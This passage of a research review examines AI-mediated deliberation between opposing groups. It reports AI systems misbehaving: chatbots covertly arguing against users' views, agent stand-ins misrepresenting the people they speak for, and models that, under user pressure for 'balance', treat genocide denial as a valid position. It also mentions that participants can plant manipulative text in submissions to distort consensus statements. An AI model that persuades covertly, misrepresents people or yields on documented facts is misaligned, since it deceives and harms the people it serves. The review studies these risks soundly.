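Researchers could separate most of these explanations by keeping a statement's wording the same and changing where people believe it came from. Everyone would write an opinion, as before. Some would then read their group's statement. Others would also read their group's statement, but would believe that it came from a group of strangers. The rest would read a balanced list of the statement's arguments, of the same length and without a conclusion. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

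| Explanation | Statement labelled as their group's | Statement labelled as strangers' | Balanced list of arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Positions converge | Positions converge | Positions converge |
| Persuasive wording | Positions converge | Positions converge | Little change |
| Conformity | Positions converge | Little change | Little change |

Participants' wish to please the researchers could produce the same pattern as conformity. To distinguish the two, the researchers could tell half the participants that the study is about how people keep their differences. They should also ask participants about the same issues a month later, in a survey that appears unrelated.

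Who participants think wrote a statement matters too. In their *Science* letter "AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes," Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) call for research into how people's perceptions of the system affect the results. In an article for *Communications of the ACM*, Sætra asks whether people would judge identical statements differently if they thought a human had written them. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning participants to be told that either a person or a program wrote the text.

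An experiment on group discussion shows the value of such controls. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three activities before they discussed a policy in groups of three. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons and assumptions without taking a side. Some answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an irrelevant video. Discussions after the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher in quality than those after the video and 0.27 higher than those after solitary reflection, mainly in groups whose members disagreed. An LLM scored the quality, and the researchers checked a sample of 108 messages by hand.

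They also measured people's positions three times: at the start, after the private reflection and after the group discussion. Opinions changed during the reflection among people who had used the chatbot, and during the discussion among everyone else. Without the middle measurement, the chatbot users' changes would have looked like effects of the discussion. Tessler and colleagues measured positions only before and after the whole session, so they can't tell whether people changed their positions when they read the first statement, wrote their critiques or saw the revision.

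### Later systems

Researchers who followed up this work in 2025 and 2026 mostly changed the procedure or reused existing data, and did not repeat the original experiment with new people. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), for example, tests how robustly LLMs write consensus statements, using opinions that 1,034 people wrote in a British experiment in 2023. Reusing old opinions can reveal faults in a model, but it can't show whether a new group of people would converge.

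The choice of model affects how much a joint text differs from what people first wrote. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) compared three LLMs in discussions of the United Nations' development goals. ChatGPT's proposals stayed close to participants' initial positions, while those of Mistral Large 2 and AI21 Jamba were further away but users eventually accepted them. People's acceptance of a text is therefore a poor guide to how much of their original view it contains. The study compared the wording of texts, so it doesn't show whether users changed their minds or merely settled for the proposal.

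Other successors remove people from most of the process. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained LLMs to stand in for individual participants while a group looks for consensus. They count a stand-in as successful if the procedure reaches the same outcome as it would have with the real person. By that standard, a stand-in can succeed while misstating the person's reasons, which people in an identity-based conflict may care about as much as the outcome.

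The public platform *Habermolt* uses AI stand-ins, which interview users, store what they learn and can then join discussions without them. Opinions that the agents wrote from stored notes were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those they wrote after interviewing users about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Users could correct what an agent wrote for them, but only 8 of 91 did.

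This flattens disagreement without changing anyone's mind. The group appears to agree because similar programs wrote everyone's opinions, and the people those programs represent may never find out. Even when a user corrects her agent, the platform can't tell whether the agent got her view wrong or her view has changed. *Habermolt* proposes asking users which it was. The same question would be useful after any AI-mediated discussion, because it distinguishes people who changed their minds from those who were never well represented.

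### What the experiments leave open for identity conflicts

The Habermas Machine's participants were strangers living in one country at peace. None of them had lost a relative or a home to others in their group, or had to explain a concession to a community that might call it treason. Tessler and colleagues see no reason to think that their results depend on anything specific to the UK. That may be right for policy debates in other stable democracies, but the results are little help in predicting what would happen if Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees used the system.

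The researchers used an LLM to generate 10,000 questions from 175 examples, and kept about 5,500 after removing those likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández objects that they don't explain what counted as offensive or extremist. It was sensible to protect paid volunteers, but a question such as who should govern Jerusalem could easily provoke offensive comments, so the filter may have removed the kind of dispute that needs a mediator in identity-based conflicts.

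Minorities in these experiments were also temporary, since someone outnumbered on the voting age could be in the majority on the next question. In Quebec, Muslim teachers would be outnumbered every time the question concerned religion, and a small drift towards the majority in each discussion could add up to a large loss for them. They also have more to lose, because the law affects their jobs but would leave most of their opponents' lives unchanged. The machine's simulated election gives everyone's ranking equal weight. In *A Fair Habermas Machine Should Account for Unequal Stakes*, Spang and Coeckelbergh call for a system that accounts for differences in stakes.

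The statements had no consequences, so participants had little reason to lie. The 2026 follow-up leaves open whether people would take part in good faith if the outcome mattered. A party to a real conflict could exaggerate its demands in the opening opinion and then present a retreat to its true position as a concession, and the machine would have no way to detect this.

The model's predictions might also be wrong for honest participants. It was trained on rankings by British volunteers, and Tessler and colleagues caution that such a model may be less accurate for people unlike them. A model trained on thousands of rankings about taxes and voting could easily underestimate how strongly a refugee would object to the phrase "fair compensation". The group's statement would then be selected using a wrong prediction of her ranking.

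The experiments also do not show how long the convergence lasts, because participants last rated their positions at the end of the session. In other studies, the effects of contact and chatbot conversations have often faded within days or weeks. A sensible next trial would use a dispute over identity without recent violence, such as the one in Quebec, with equal numbers from each side. Groups would be free to reject every statement, and a month later participants would report what they think of the law and whether the statement had described their objection fairly.

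## Experiments with AI in conversations across a divide

People who use the Habermas Machine never message each other, but other AI systems take part in conversations, either by helping two opponents talk or by standing in for one of them. In several experiments, these systems improved people's feelings. The improvement had usually faded by the time researchers checked again, and there is much less evidence that people's behavior changed.

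### Rephrasing messages about gun control

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an October 2022 test of a writing assistant built on GPT-3, an early LLM. The researchers recruited 1,574 Americans for online chats and paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who thought the laws were about right or too strict. In some pairs, one person had the assistant. It regularly held back that person's message and offered three alternatives: one restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that people can legitimately disagree, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit the text or keep the original. Writers accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the time.

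The assistant benefited the user's conversation partner more than the user. People whose partner received at least one suggestion scored the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected. They were also about 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents in general, and about 6 points more willing in conversations that ran to full length. People who used the assistant didn't rate the conversation higher, but they too became more respectful of opponents.

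Views on gun policy moved slightly in all the chats, but no more with the assistant than without it. Argyle and colleagues had predicted this and welcomed it, because they wanted people to feel understood without pushing them towards any policy. Nearly three months later, they no longer found any of the benefits.

In later experiments, Argyle (2025) found roughly the reverse. Persuasive messages from AI made some people's attitudes more moderate, but had weaker and inconsistent effects on their respect for opponents. A mediator therefore shouldn't assume that better dialogue will bring people's views closer together, or that people whose views move closer will respect each other more.

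The writing assistant could still flatten a disagreement. An automated analysis found that the new messages covered the same topics as the originals. But a message can stay on topic and lose its force, and the new messages contained more hedges, words such as "perhaps" that make a speaker sound less certain. The partner saw only the version the writer sent. Suppose a gun owner types "you people just want to disarm us" but sends "I can see you care about safety" instead. His partner may feel respected by someone who doesn't respect her, and she hasn't learned what he fears. Giving the writer the final choice reduces this risk, and the assistant could reduce it further by asking whether the new version still contains his objection.

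### A mediator in an angry dispute

Hale and Gratch compared an AI mediator with novice human mediators and with no mediator, using a dispute with no political content. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. All 164 participants played the seller, and an LLM played the buyer. Participants divided 100 points among the issues to show what mattered most to them, and could earn a bonus for a deal that matched those priorities.

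Another LLM rated the emotion in each message on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from an average of 0.24 just before the AI mediator spoke to 0.18 just afterwards. It did not fall significantly after human mediators spoke. The ratings agreed moderately with people's own judgments of anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all with their judgments of sadness (0.10). The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how an AI mediator would handle grief, which matters far more in a war than in a dispute over a jersey.

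Calmer sellers did not clearly reach more agreements. Someone walked away from 47 per cent of the disputes with an AI mediator, 58 per cent with a human mediator and 54 per cent with no mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance.

The AI suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. In one case it proposed that the buyer post a brief apology, and that the seller remove a review and give a 20 per cent store credit. In a conflict between two peoples, exchanging an apology for money could be a taboo trade-off. The mediators' instructions listed reasons to intervene, such as insults and deadlock, but did not require them to find out first whether either side thought an issue should not be traded.

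### A chatbot that speaks for an absent group

Hata and colleagues based their chatbot, GroupEnvoy, on a discussion among three Chinese students about how to prevent conflict between Japanese and Chinese residents of a fictional dormitory. Seventeen Japanese students then worked on the same problem in small groups. Nine consulted the chatbot, and the other eight read a document with the same information.

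Both groups of students improved on seven of eight measures, including their attitudes towards Chinese people, but no measure improved significantly more with the chatbot. Anxiety about contact fell by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale among those who used the chatbot and by 0.34 among those who read the document. Hata and colleagues consider this difference promising and suspect that the study was too small to confirm it. However, the chatbot group started out more anxious (5.30 against 4.40) and the two groups finished almost level (4.13 and 4.06), so the larger fall may only reflect the higher starting point.

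The interviews are more informative than the scores. Three of the nine students who used the chatbot relied on it to consider the Chinese students' perspective for them. One said, "I did not actively put myself in their position." Several suspected that the chatbot was accommodating them, although its instructions prohibited it from endorsing proposals that contradicted what the Chinese students had said. A student who noticed this objected that a conversation between cultures is pointless if the AI ignores their differences.

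Students who read the document found it easier to imagine the Chinese students as individuals. Some said they now wanted to meet Chinese students, while the chatbot's users mostly described themselves as less reluctant. This contrast did not appear in the questionnaires, where the stated intention to meet Chinese students rose by 0.7 points in both conditions. Nobody checked whether any participants later met Chinese students.

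Hata and colleagues also asked two of the three Chinese students to review 30 of the chatbot's replies. One judged that 29 of them matched what the group had said or believed, and the other accepted 28. In the remaining replies, the chatbot mixed up members' biographies or made claims with no basis in the discussion. Any system that speaks for absent people should be checked this way, but the check shows only whether the chatbot represented these three students accurately, and they may not be typical of Chinese students in Japan.

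### Arguing with a chatbot

A chatbot can also represent a position without claiming to speak for particular people. For *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 Americans and published their analysis plan in advance. In the main comparison, some participants defended their own view on an issue such as postal voting, and others argued against their own view. The chatbot always took the side opposite the one the participant was arguing, and either debated to win or looked for common ground. Another 58 of the 527 wrote an essay alone.

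Zhu and colleagues found that people who defended their own view against the chatbot moved further towards the other position than people who played devil's advocate. The gap between their opinions of allies and opponents also shrank more, and both differences were about 0.2 standard deviations. Research on classroom debates had led the team to expect the opposite. The result probably arose because people defending their own view heard the chatbot argue against them, while the devil's advocates heard it defend what they already believed. Devil's advocates who faced the chatbot also reported less understanding of the other side than people who wrote a devil's advocate essay on their own.

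People who defended their own view did not become more committed to it when the chatbot was aggressive, and they softened about as much in a debate as in a friendly discussion. People assigned to play devil's advocate did better in a friendly discussion. About 17 per cent of them failed to argue the side they had been given, so the results probably understate how effective the exercise was.

The comparison with essay writers is weaker because there were few of them. Among people defending their own view, those who talked with the chatbot changed their position by 0.43 standard deviations more than those who wrote an essay, but the evidence that they also became warmer towards opponents was borderline (p = 0.058). Their support for democratic norms fell relative to the essay writers', but this result needs caution because 44 per cent of participants began with the highest possible score and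 could not go up.

Two weeks later, the gap in warmth towards allies and opponents had widened again. The second session was about a new issue, so it doesn't show how long people stayed warmer towards their opponents on the first issue. Changes of position did not spread to other issues either.

The chatbot argued for the opposing view, so that view remained fully visible in these conversations, but only the human could change position. If supporters and opponents of the Quebec law each argued with a chatbot that took the other side, both might soften, and a survey would show their positions converging even though neither group had heard from the other. People also seem able to warm to opponents without agreeing with them. Among people who had defended their own view, changes of position could account for only about 15 per cent of the extra warmth.

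### Shared and separate identities

In their experiment on attitudes to immigrants, Jeboda and colleagues gave the LLM different instructions for each kind of conversation. Each conversation lasted five rounds. The table shows the instructions and how participants responded. The change in how far participants saw immigrants as a separate group is measured relative to those who talked about technology.

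| Message | Instruction about group differences | Change in seeing a separate group (standard deviations) | Willingness to act for immigrants (1 to 7) | Average sign-ups for news from three charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares one American identity | Play them down | −0.32 | 3.85 | 0.30 |
| Immigrants are both Latin American and American | Present them as valuable | −0.29 | 3.54 | 0.31 |
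| Immigrants are a separate group | Stress them | −0.04 | 3.51 | 0.17 |
| Technology in daily life | Avoid the subject | Comparison group | 3.45 | 0.27 |

Both messages about a shared American identity made people less likely to see immigrants as a separate group. The message about a dual identity also strengthened the belief that immigrants belong to both groups. The message that played down differences was meant mainly to lead people to see everyone as a single group, but it did not. A mediator may therefore be able to weaken the sense of "us" and "them" without hiding what distinguishes the two groups.

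The results for willingness to act are less favourable to this approach. Only the message that played down differences raised it significantly above the comparison group, which had a conversation about technology. This is weak evidence because the overall difference between the four conditions was not significant. Compared with the same group, none of the messages significantly changed beliefs about the value of diversity or sign-ups, the only behaviour the researchers measured.

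Unexpectedly, about 65 per cent of the people who had heard the message about one American identity misidentified it afterwards, and nearly half of those thought it had been about dual identities. Independent readers confirmed that the LLM had followed its instructions. Jeboda and colleagues then relaxed their rule for excluding inattentive participants, so the final sample included people who had confused the two messages. The messages may be hard to tell apart, or some people may have kept the group difference in mind even though the LLM played it down.

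No immigrants took part. If they had, a friendly conversation might have led them to expect support that the White participants did not plan to give, as in the experiments on the irony of harmony.

### When mediation becomes persuasion

The chatbots in the last two experiments promoted a view, whereas a mediator is supposed to let the parties reach their own conclusions. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is useful, but a mediator needs a stricter standard, because even honest persuasion can mean arguing for one side.

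How much this matters depends on how persuasive AI is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations in four experiments. In most of them, an AI or a human tried to persuade people to support a British policy proposal. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human, depending on the group.

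The AI changed behaviour too. When it asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, it raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The AI's effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points over five to ten months.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than coached debaters. A mediator that keeps its messages short would probably influence people less, but it could still have some effect, since the coached debaters shifted opinions by almost 10 points.

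False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. If an AI mediator summarises the history of a conflict wrongly, the parties may not notice, so the mediator should let both sides check its factual claims.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found much less influence in everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably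 overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people to sit through a political argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also sees no evidence that the strong effects in studies have carried over outside them.

This is less reassuring for mediation than for ordinary chatbots. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot had to wait for its user to mention economic policy. People in mediation have already agreed to discuss their dispute, perhaps for hours, so a slanted mediator would have many more chances to influence them. They may also be less guarded with a mediator than with an open advocate. Nobody has measured whether a slanted mediator's influence would be closer to 1 point or to 21.

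A person can also keep the same position but become less confident in it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's political views. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs, in some cases for up to 21 days, with no evidence that they could increase it. Lower confidence is good when someone was too sure of a mistaken fact, but in mediation it could also make one party less willing to press a just complaint. Researchers should therefore measure both positions and confidence, even when the AI is only supposed to improve the dialogue.

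### What a simulated opponent cannot replace

In experiments that Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An LLM wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking with a person. Those who knew they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They apparently saw little point in trying to convince a program whose opinions they thought were fixed.

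Other researchers see an opportunity in similar results. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument, and less hostile to the other side, when they thought the argument came from an AI. Both accounts may be right, because someone who doesn't feel attacked may listen more carefully but may also leave a weak argument unanswered. The second effect is a problem when a chatbot such as CONSIDER presents an opposing moral view, because its user may soften her position without testing her own reasons.

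A simulated opponent also removes the consequences of speaking. One of GroupEnvoy's users felt at ease because "the other party would not be hurt" by a clumsy remark. The chatbot is therefore a good place to rehearse an awkward question, but someone who has only rehearsed with it has not yet had to see that they have offended a person, apologise and carry on talking. Enemies who will live in the same town need to know they can do this with each other.

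The people the chatbot represents lose more. The three Chinese students gave their opinions once, and the chatbot then held the conversations without them. They never learned what the Japanese students thought of their proposals. People in their position miss the benefit of being heard that Bruneau and Saxe found among Palestinians. A chatbot could collect a refugee's story and tell it to thousands of people on the other side without giving her any sign that anyone had listened. If those people agreed, it could at least pass their replies back to her.

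Reading about the other side, or hearing its arguments from a program, may still be better than avoiding it. Zhu and colleagues note that their experiment could not separate the effect of talking with an AI from the effect of having any conversation, because no participant argued with a human. Researchers would need to compare a simulated opponent with a real one and measure the effects on both groups.

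AI can also widen a conversation without replacing anyone in it. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that adds missing perspectives to a discussion, and found that it broadened the range of arguments even when people knew it was an AI. Hata and colleagues cite an experiment in Afghanistan in which an AI facilitator led live discussions between members of different ethnic groups, and participants became less prejudiced and less anxious about one another. This approach requires a common language and people willing to meet. Where those are missing, a simulated opponent may be the only contact available, and its designers should plan how to move people from it to a real conversation.

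## Tests of how models treat dissent and give conflict advice

A mediator that leaves an objection out of a summary can do harm before anyone starts talking. Researchers look for such faults by giving many LLMs the same material and comparing what they write. These tests cover more models than live experiments do, but software often judges the responses.

### Minority opinions in summaries

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (October 2025) collected written opinions from 3,000 Americans, each on one of ten questions. Half the questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and half were open-ended, such as how to improve tipping. Five LLMs summarised the opinions. Another 4,500 people then wrote their own opinions, and each rated a summary on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers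 should use it.

The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that predicts how someone with a given opinion would rate a given summary. Its predictions correlated only moderately with people's real ratings (0.48), but the best general-purpose LLM in the comparison reached about 0.20. The small model then scored summaries by 18 LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

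The researchers measured minority coverage using two definitions of a minority. For the first, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives, and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most Americans. People who said yes had lower representation scores than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For the second, the researchers used software to find opinions that were unlike the rest. Across all ten questions, these unusual opinions scored about 0.036 lower. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the difference was only about 0.001.

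The gap is consistent but fairly small. One point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on the model's scale, so 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point and 0.08 is about 0.6. All 18 LLMs had a similar gap (0.031 to 0.040), so an organiser could not have avoided it by choosing another of these models.

The two definitions picked out mostly different people, with an overlap of less than 10 per cent. People who considered themselves a minority often wrote that they were unsure. The software picked out odd content, such as a comment about using AI for help with brewing kombucha, which a summary could omit without flattening any moral disagreement. Neither definition identifies people who take the less popular side of a moral question, so the results are only indirect evidence about how a summary would treat moral absolutists. The scoring model may also be less accurate for unusual opinions because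 its training data contained fewer of them.

In the paper's test, researchers gave two LLMs lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and checked whether the summaries represented comments better in some positions than in others. They found no consistent pattern. This result doesn't support the warning in the paper's abstract that the order of the opinions can bias a summary. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) repeats that warning.

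In October 2026, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* described how participants can also deliberately distort the consensus statements that LLMs draft by including manipulative text in their submissions.

### Why minorities did better in live experiments

The Habermas Machine gave minority opinions at least proportional weight, and its scale and method may explain why its results differ from these. It writes for about five people, uses a trained model to choose among drafts and revises the chosen draft after critiques, whereas the LLMs in the summary study covered up to 1,000 opinions in a single pass.

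The critiques can't be the whole explanation, because minorities already had proportional weight in the first statements. Group size probably matters too, since a paragraph can cover five people's views but not a thousand, but the summary study gives this little support. Average scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100 and then levelled off, and the gap for unusual opinions was about the same with 300 opinions as with 1,000. The study included no groups as small as five.

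The two projects also used different measures. Tessler and colleagues estimated how far a statement leaned towards each side, whereas the summary study estimated how well a text represented each person's opinion. Researchers could apply both measures to the same opinions, then add the critique round and the trained selection one at a time to see which helps minorities.

### Simulated groups that agree too easily

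Testing a mediation procedure on real enemies is slow and risky, so designers may simulate them instead. Chooi and colleagues, for example, tested their voting rules on simulated voters. Such tests can mislead designers if simulated people agree more readily than real ones.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) uses a well-known logic puzzle, the Wason selection task. People are shown cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "every card with a vowel has an even number on the back". The right answer is to turn over the vowels and the odd numbers, but many people start with a different answer.

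Shao took records of 100 groups that had discussed the puzzle and created an LLM agent for each participant, giving it that person's original answer. The agents then held their own discussion without seeing the human one. They all ran on the same DeepSeek model, in either its chat mode or its slower reasoning mode. The table shows how often everyone in a group ended with the same answer.

| Groups compared | People | Agents in chat mode | Agents in reasoning mode |
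|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 groups | 24.0% | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| The 45 groups in which every person spoke | 51.1% | 85.2% | 95.6% |

The first row exaggerates the difference. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, and their old answers were carried forward in the records, which often broke a group's unanimity. The second row is a fairer comparison and still shows gaps of 34 and 44 percentage points. Shao chose it after seeing the results, which would normally be a reason for caution, but another comparison, using the answers people actually submitted in 98 groups, produced almost identical gaps.

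Agreement was also a poor sign that the agents were right. Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" so that the agents could not recall the famous solution. In reasoning mode, 98.7 per cent of groups still reached agreement, but 74 per cent of groups agreed on a wrong answer.

In chat mode, agreement on the original puzzle fell from 87 to 31 per cent when the agents could not read one another's messages, so most of it came from the discussion. In reasoning mode, 91 per cent of groups agreed even without seeing the messages, probably because copies of the same model solved the puzzle in the same way. If a designer uses one model to play both sides of a conflict, agreement between the two sides may likewise come from the similarity of the copies.

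A dispute over a shrine has no correct answer for agents to find. Shao also ran a small trial, with 20 people in five groups, based on a Japanese classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring. The agents held their assigned opinions more firmly than the people did. The trial is too small to establish much, but it suggests that designers can't correct simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount of agreement.

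### Advice for people in conflict zones

People in conflicts also ask chatbots what to do. *AI on the Frontline* (Freeman and Bussemaker, 2025) reports a test of such advice, carried out for the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), an international peacebuilding organisation. On 26 June 2025, the researchers gave three scenarios based on IFIT's work in Syria, Sudan and Mexico to six chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek v3 and Mistral's Le Chat. Two teams of five people scored the replies on ten criteria drawn from professional practice.

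On each criterion, IFIT gave 10 points for a "strong yes", 5 for a "yes", 0 for a "no" and −5 for a "strong no". A "yes" on every criterion would total 50, which IFIT treats as a pass. The average score was 27.

The chatbots did best on taking a "local-first approach" (5.7 out of 10). They did worst on asking about the user's goals (0.1) and the situation (0.2), and on warning of risks (2.2). IFIT's *From Prompt to Peace* (2025) describes a reply that recommended contacting Arab, Christian and Turkmen leaders in Aleppo without asking whether this would be safe. Another advised a civic leader in an active conflict zone to "stay visible, organised, and persistent", but did not mention that this could be fatal.

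IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI’s Main Weaknesses* (2025) reports that the average score rose by 17.3 points in a second round, when researchers put a paragraph on good practice before two of the scenarios. ChatGPT passed with 59.7 and DeepSeek with 50.3. The paragraph was based on the scoring criteria, so the models were partly being told what they would be scored on. But a chatbot that asks about a user's goals is more useful, even if it asks only because it was instructed to. Even with the instructions, the average score for asking about goals was only 2.8 out of 10.

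Developers have since replaced most of these models. IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports the results of repeating the original test a year later.

| Chatbot | Score in 2025 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 |

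The average rose to 37, and no chatbot passed. ChatGPT still scored lower in 2026 than it had in 2025 with the extra paragraph, although that round left out one scenario.

IFIT scored no human advisers, so it is unclear how far the chatbots fall short of them. It also scored only one reply per scenario, which penalises a chatbot that gives general advice first and asks questions later. Advising before asking may be tolerable when someone wants ideas, but it is worse in a mediator, whose first proposal may offend a party that holds the issue sacred.

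### When users ask for balance

A mediator can also flatten a conflict by giving a false view too much weight. In *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, Kryshtal (2026) ran 90 short conversations with each of nine model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. A version failed a conversation if, for example, it presented genocide denial as a valid position. Failure rates ranged from 6 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini to 47 per cent for Grok 4.

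Most versions did much worse when the user asked for "balance" about well-documented atrocities, and five of the nine failed in at least 80 per cent of these conversations. In one conversation, a user preparing a text about the 1995 Srebrenica genocide said that Serbian partners wanted more neutral language. International courts have ruled that the killings were genocide, but Grok 4 removed the word from the title and later presented genocide as one interpretation among others. Claude Sonnet 4 failed in only 7 per cent of these conversations when it had extra time to reason, the same rate as when users did not ask for balance.

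Max-min agreement could lead a drafting system to make the same mistake, because Serbs would probably approve more of a statement about "the events of July 1995" than of one that uses the word "genocide". A fair summary can report that many people reject the word without treating the courts' finding as undecided.

The exact percentages are uncertain because each kind of pressure was tested in only 15 conversations per version. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored all the conversations, including its own. Kryshtal calibrated the scoring against the judgements of two peacebuilding practitioners and found that repeated runs gave similar scores, though consistent scores can still be wrong.

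### Reactions that these tests cannot measure

The tests don't show how people in a conflict would react to what the models wrote. In the summary study, the 4,500 raters read summaries of other people's opinions, so none of them could find that a summary had left out something they wrote. An average gap of 0.3 points might mean that many people were slightly dissatisfied, or that a few found their main objection missing. An omission might matter little to someone with an unusual view on tipping, but a refugee might leave the talks if a summary doesn't mention the right of return.

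Simulated users don't solve this problem. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) tests LLMs as mediators in hostile online arguments, using a simulated environment and criteria that other LLMs wrote. An angry person might still find a high-scoring reply patronising.

A test can also use a questionable definition of success. In *CC-Mediation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had LLMs simulate arguments between people from different countries, then asked six older models when a mediator should step in. The models chose correctly 11 to 36 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for random guessing. But the "correct" point was where the researchers had told the simulated speakers to start disagreeing, and a human mediator might have let them argue longer.

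Lee and colleagues count mediation as effective if a speaker moves up a six-stage scale of attitudes to cultural difference. The scale gives a low rank to people who insist that everyone is basically the same, which is a useful safeguard against flattening. But the fourth stage requires people to see the other culture's ways as equally valid. If the Quebec teacher came to understand her opponents perfectly and agreed to live with them under a rule she dislikes, but still thought they were wrong, the mediator would have failed on this scale.

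## AI in real conflicts

Simulated disputes leave out the fear and grief of war. The best-documented attempt to use LLMs between hostile peoples during a war took place from April to July 2024, while Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza. The Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilding organisations, wanted to know which demands peacebuilders on both sides could still make together. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, by a team from ALLMEP, the software company Remesh and several universities, describes the process.

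Everyone who took part already worked for peace, so the process tested whether AI could help people who wanted to agree but had lost trust in one another. That is easier than finding terms that the settlers and refugees surveyed by Ginges and colleagues would accept.

### Three separate dialogues before the joint one

Trust between the two sides had collapsed after Hamas led an attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel went to war in Gaza. The team first held separate dialogues so that each group could work out its own position and show the others what it was ready to respect.

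The organisers recognised three groups instead of two, because Palestinian citizens of Israel may not fully identify with either Israelis or Palestinians, and a division into two sides could have marginalised them. Israeli Jews spoke first, followed by Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and then Palestinian citizens of Israel. The first group had to speak without any encouraging signal from the others, and the organisers thought the stronger side should take that risk.

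This order also let Palestinians define their priorities before they met Israelis, which one ALLMEP leader called "empowering and necessary". That was a sensible precaution, given the experiments in which friendly talk about common ground served the stronger group better, but nobody tested whether it made a difference here.

The team estimates that at least 70, 28 and 13 people participated meaningfully in the three separate dialogues, and 138 in the joint one. Only about half as many voted on all ten joint statements the team later published.

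| Group | Contributed to the joint dialogue | Voted on all ten statements |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli Jews | 109 | 50 |
| Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza | 17 | 14 |
| Palestinian citizens of Israel | 12 | 7 |
| Total | 138 | 71 |

Other accounts give different totals. ALLMEP's *AI PULSE Phase I summary* (2024) counts over 140 participants, and ALLMEP's project entry on the Paris Peace Forum website gives 420. Participants were anonymous and the team could not track them between stages, so nobody knows how many different people took part.

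### From individual answers to joint statements

All four dialogues followed the same steps:

1. Participants answer open questions anonymously, in their own language, and vote on a sample of other people's answers. Software predicts how they would have voted on the rest.
2. The team uses bridging-based ranking to pick out the answers likely to have support across different groups.
3. An LLM from OpenAI's GPT-4 series lists the distinct ideas in these answers and drafts a statement for each, keeping participants' own words where possible. Language experts check the drafts against the original answers, and representatives of all sides revise them until they consider them fair.
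4. Participants rate every statement on a five-point scale and rank the statements by how much they agree with them. AI plays no part in this vote.

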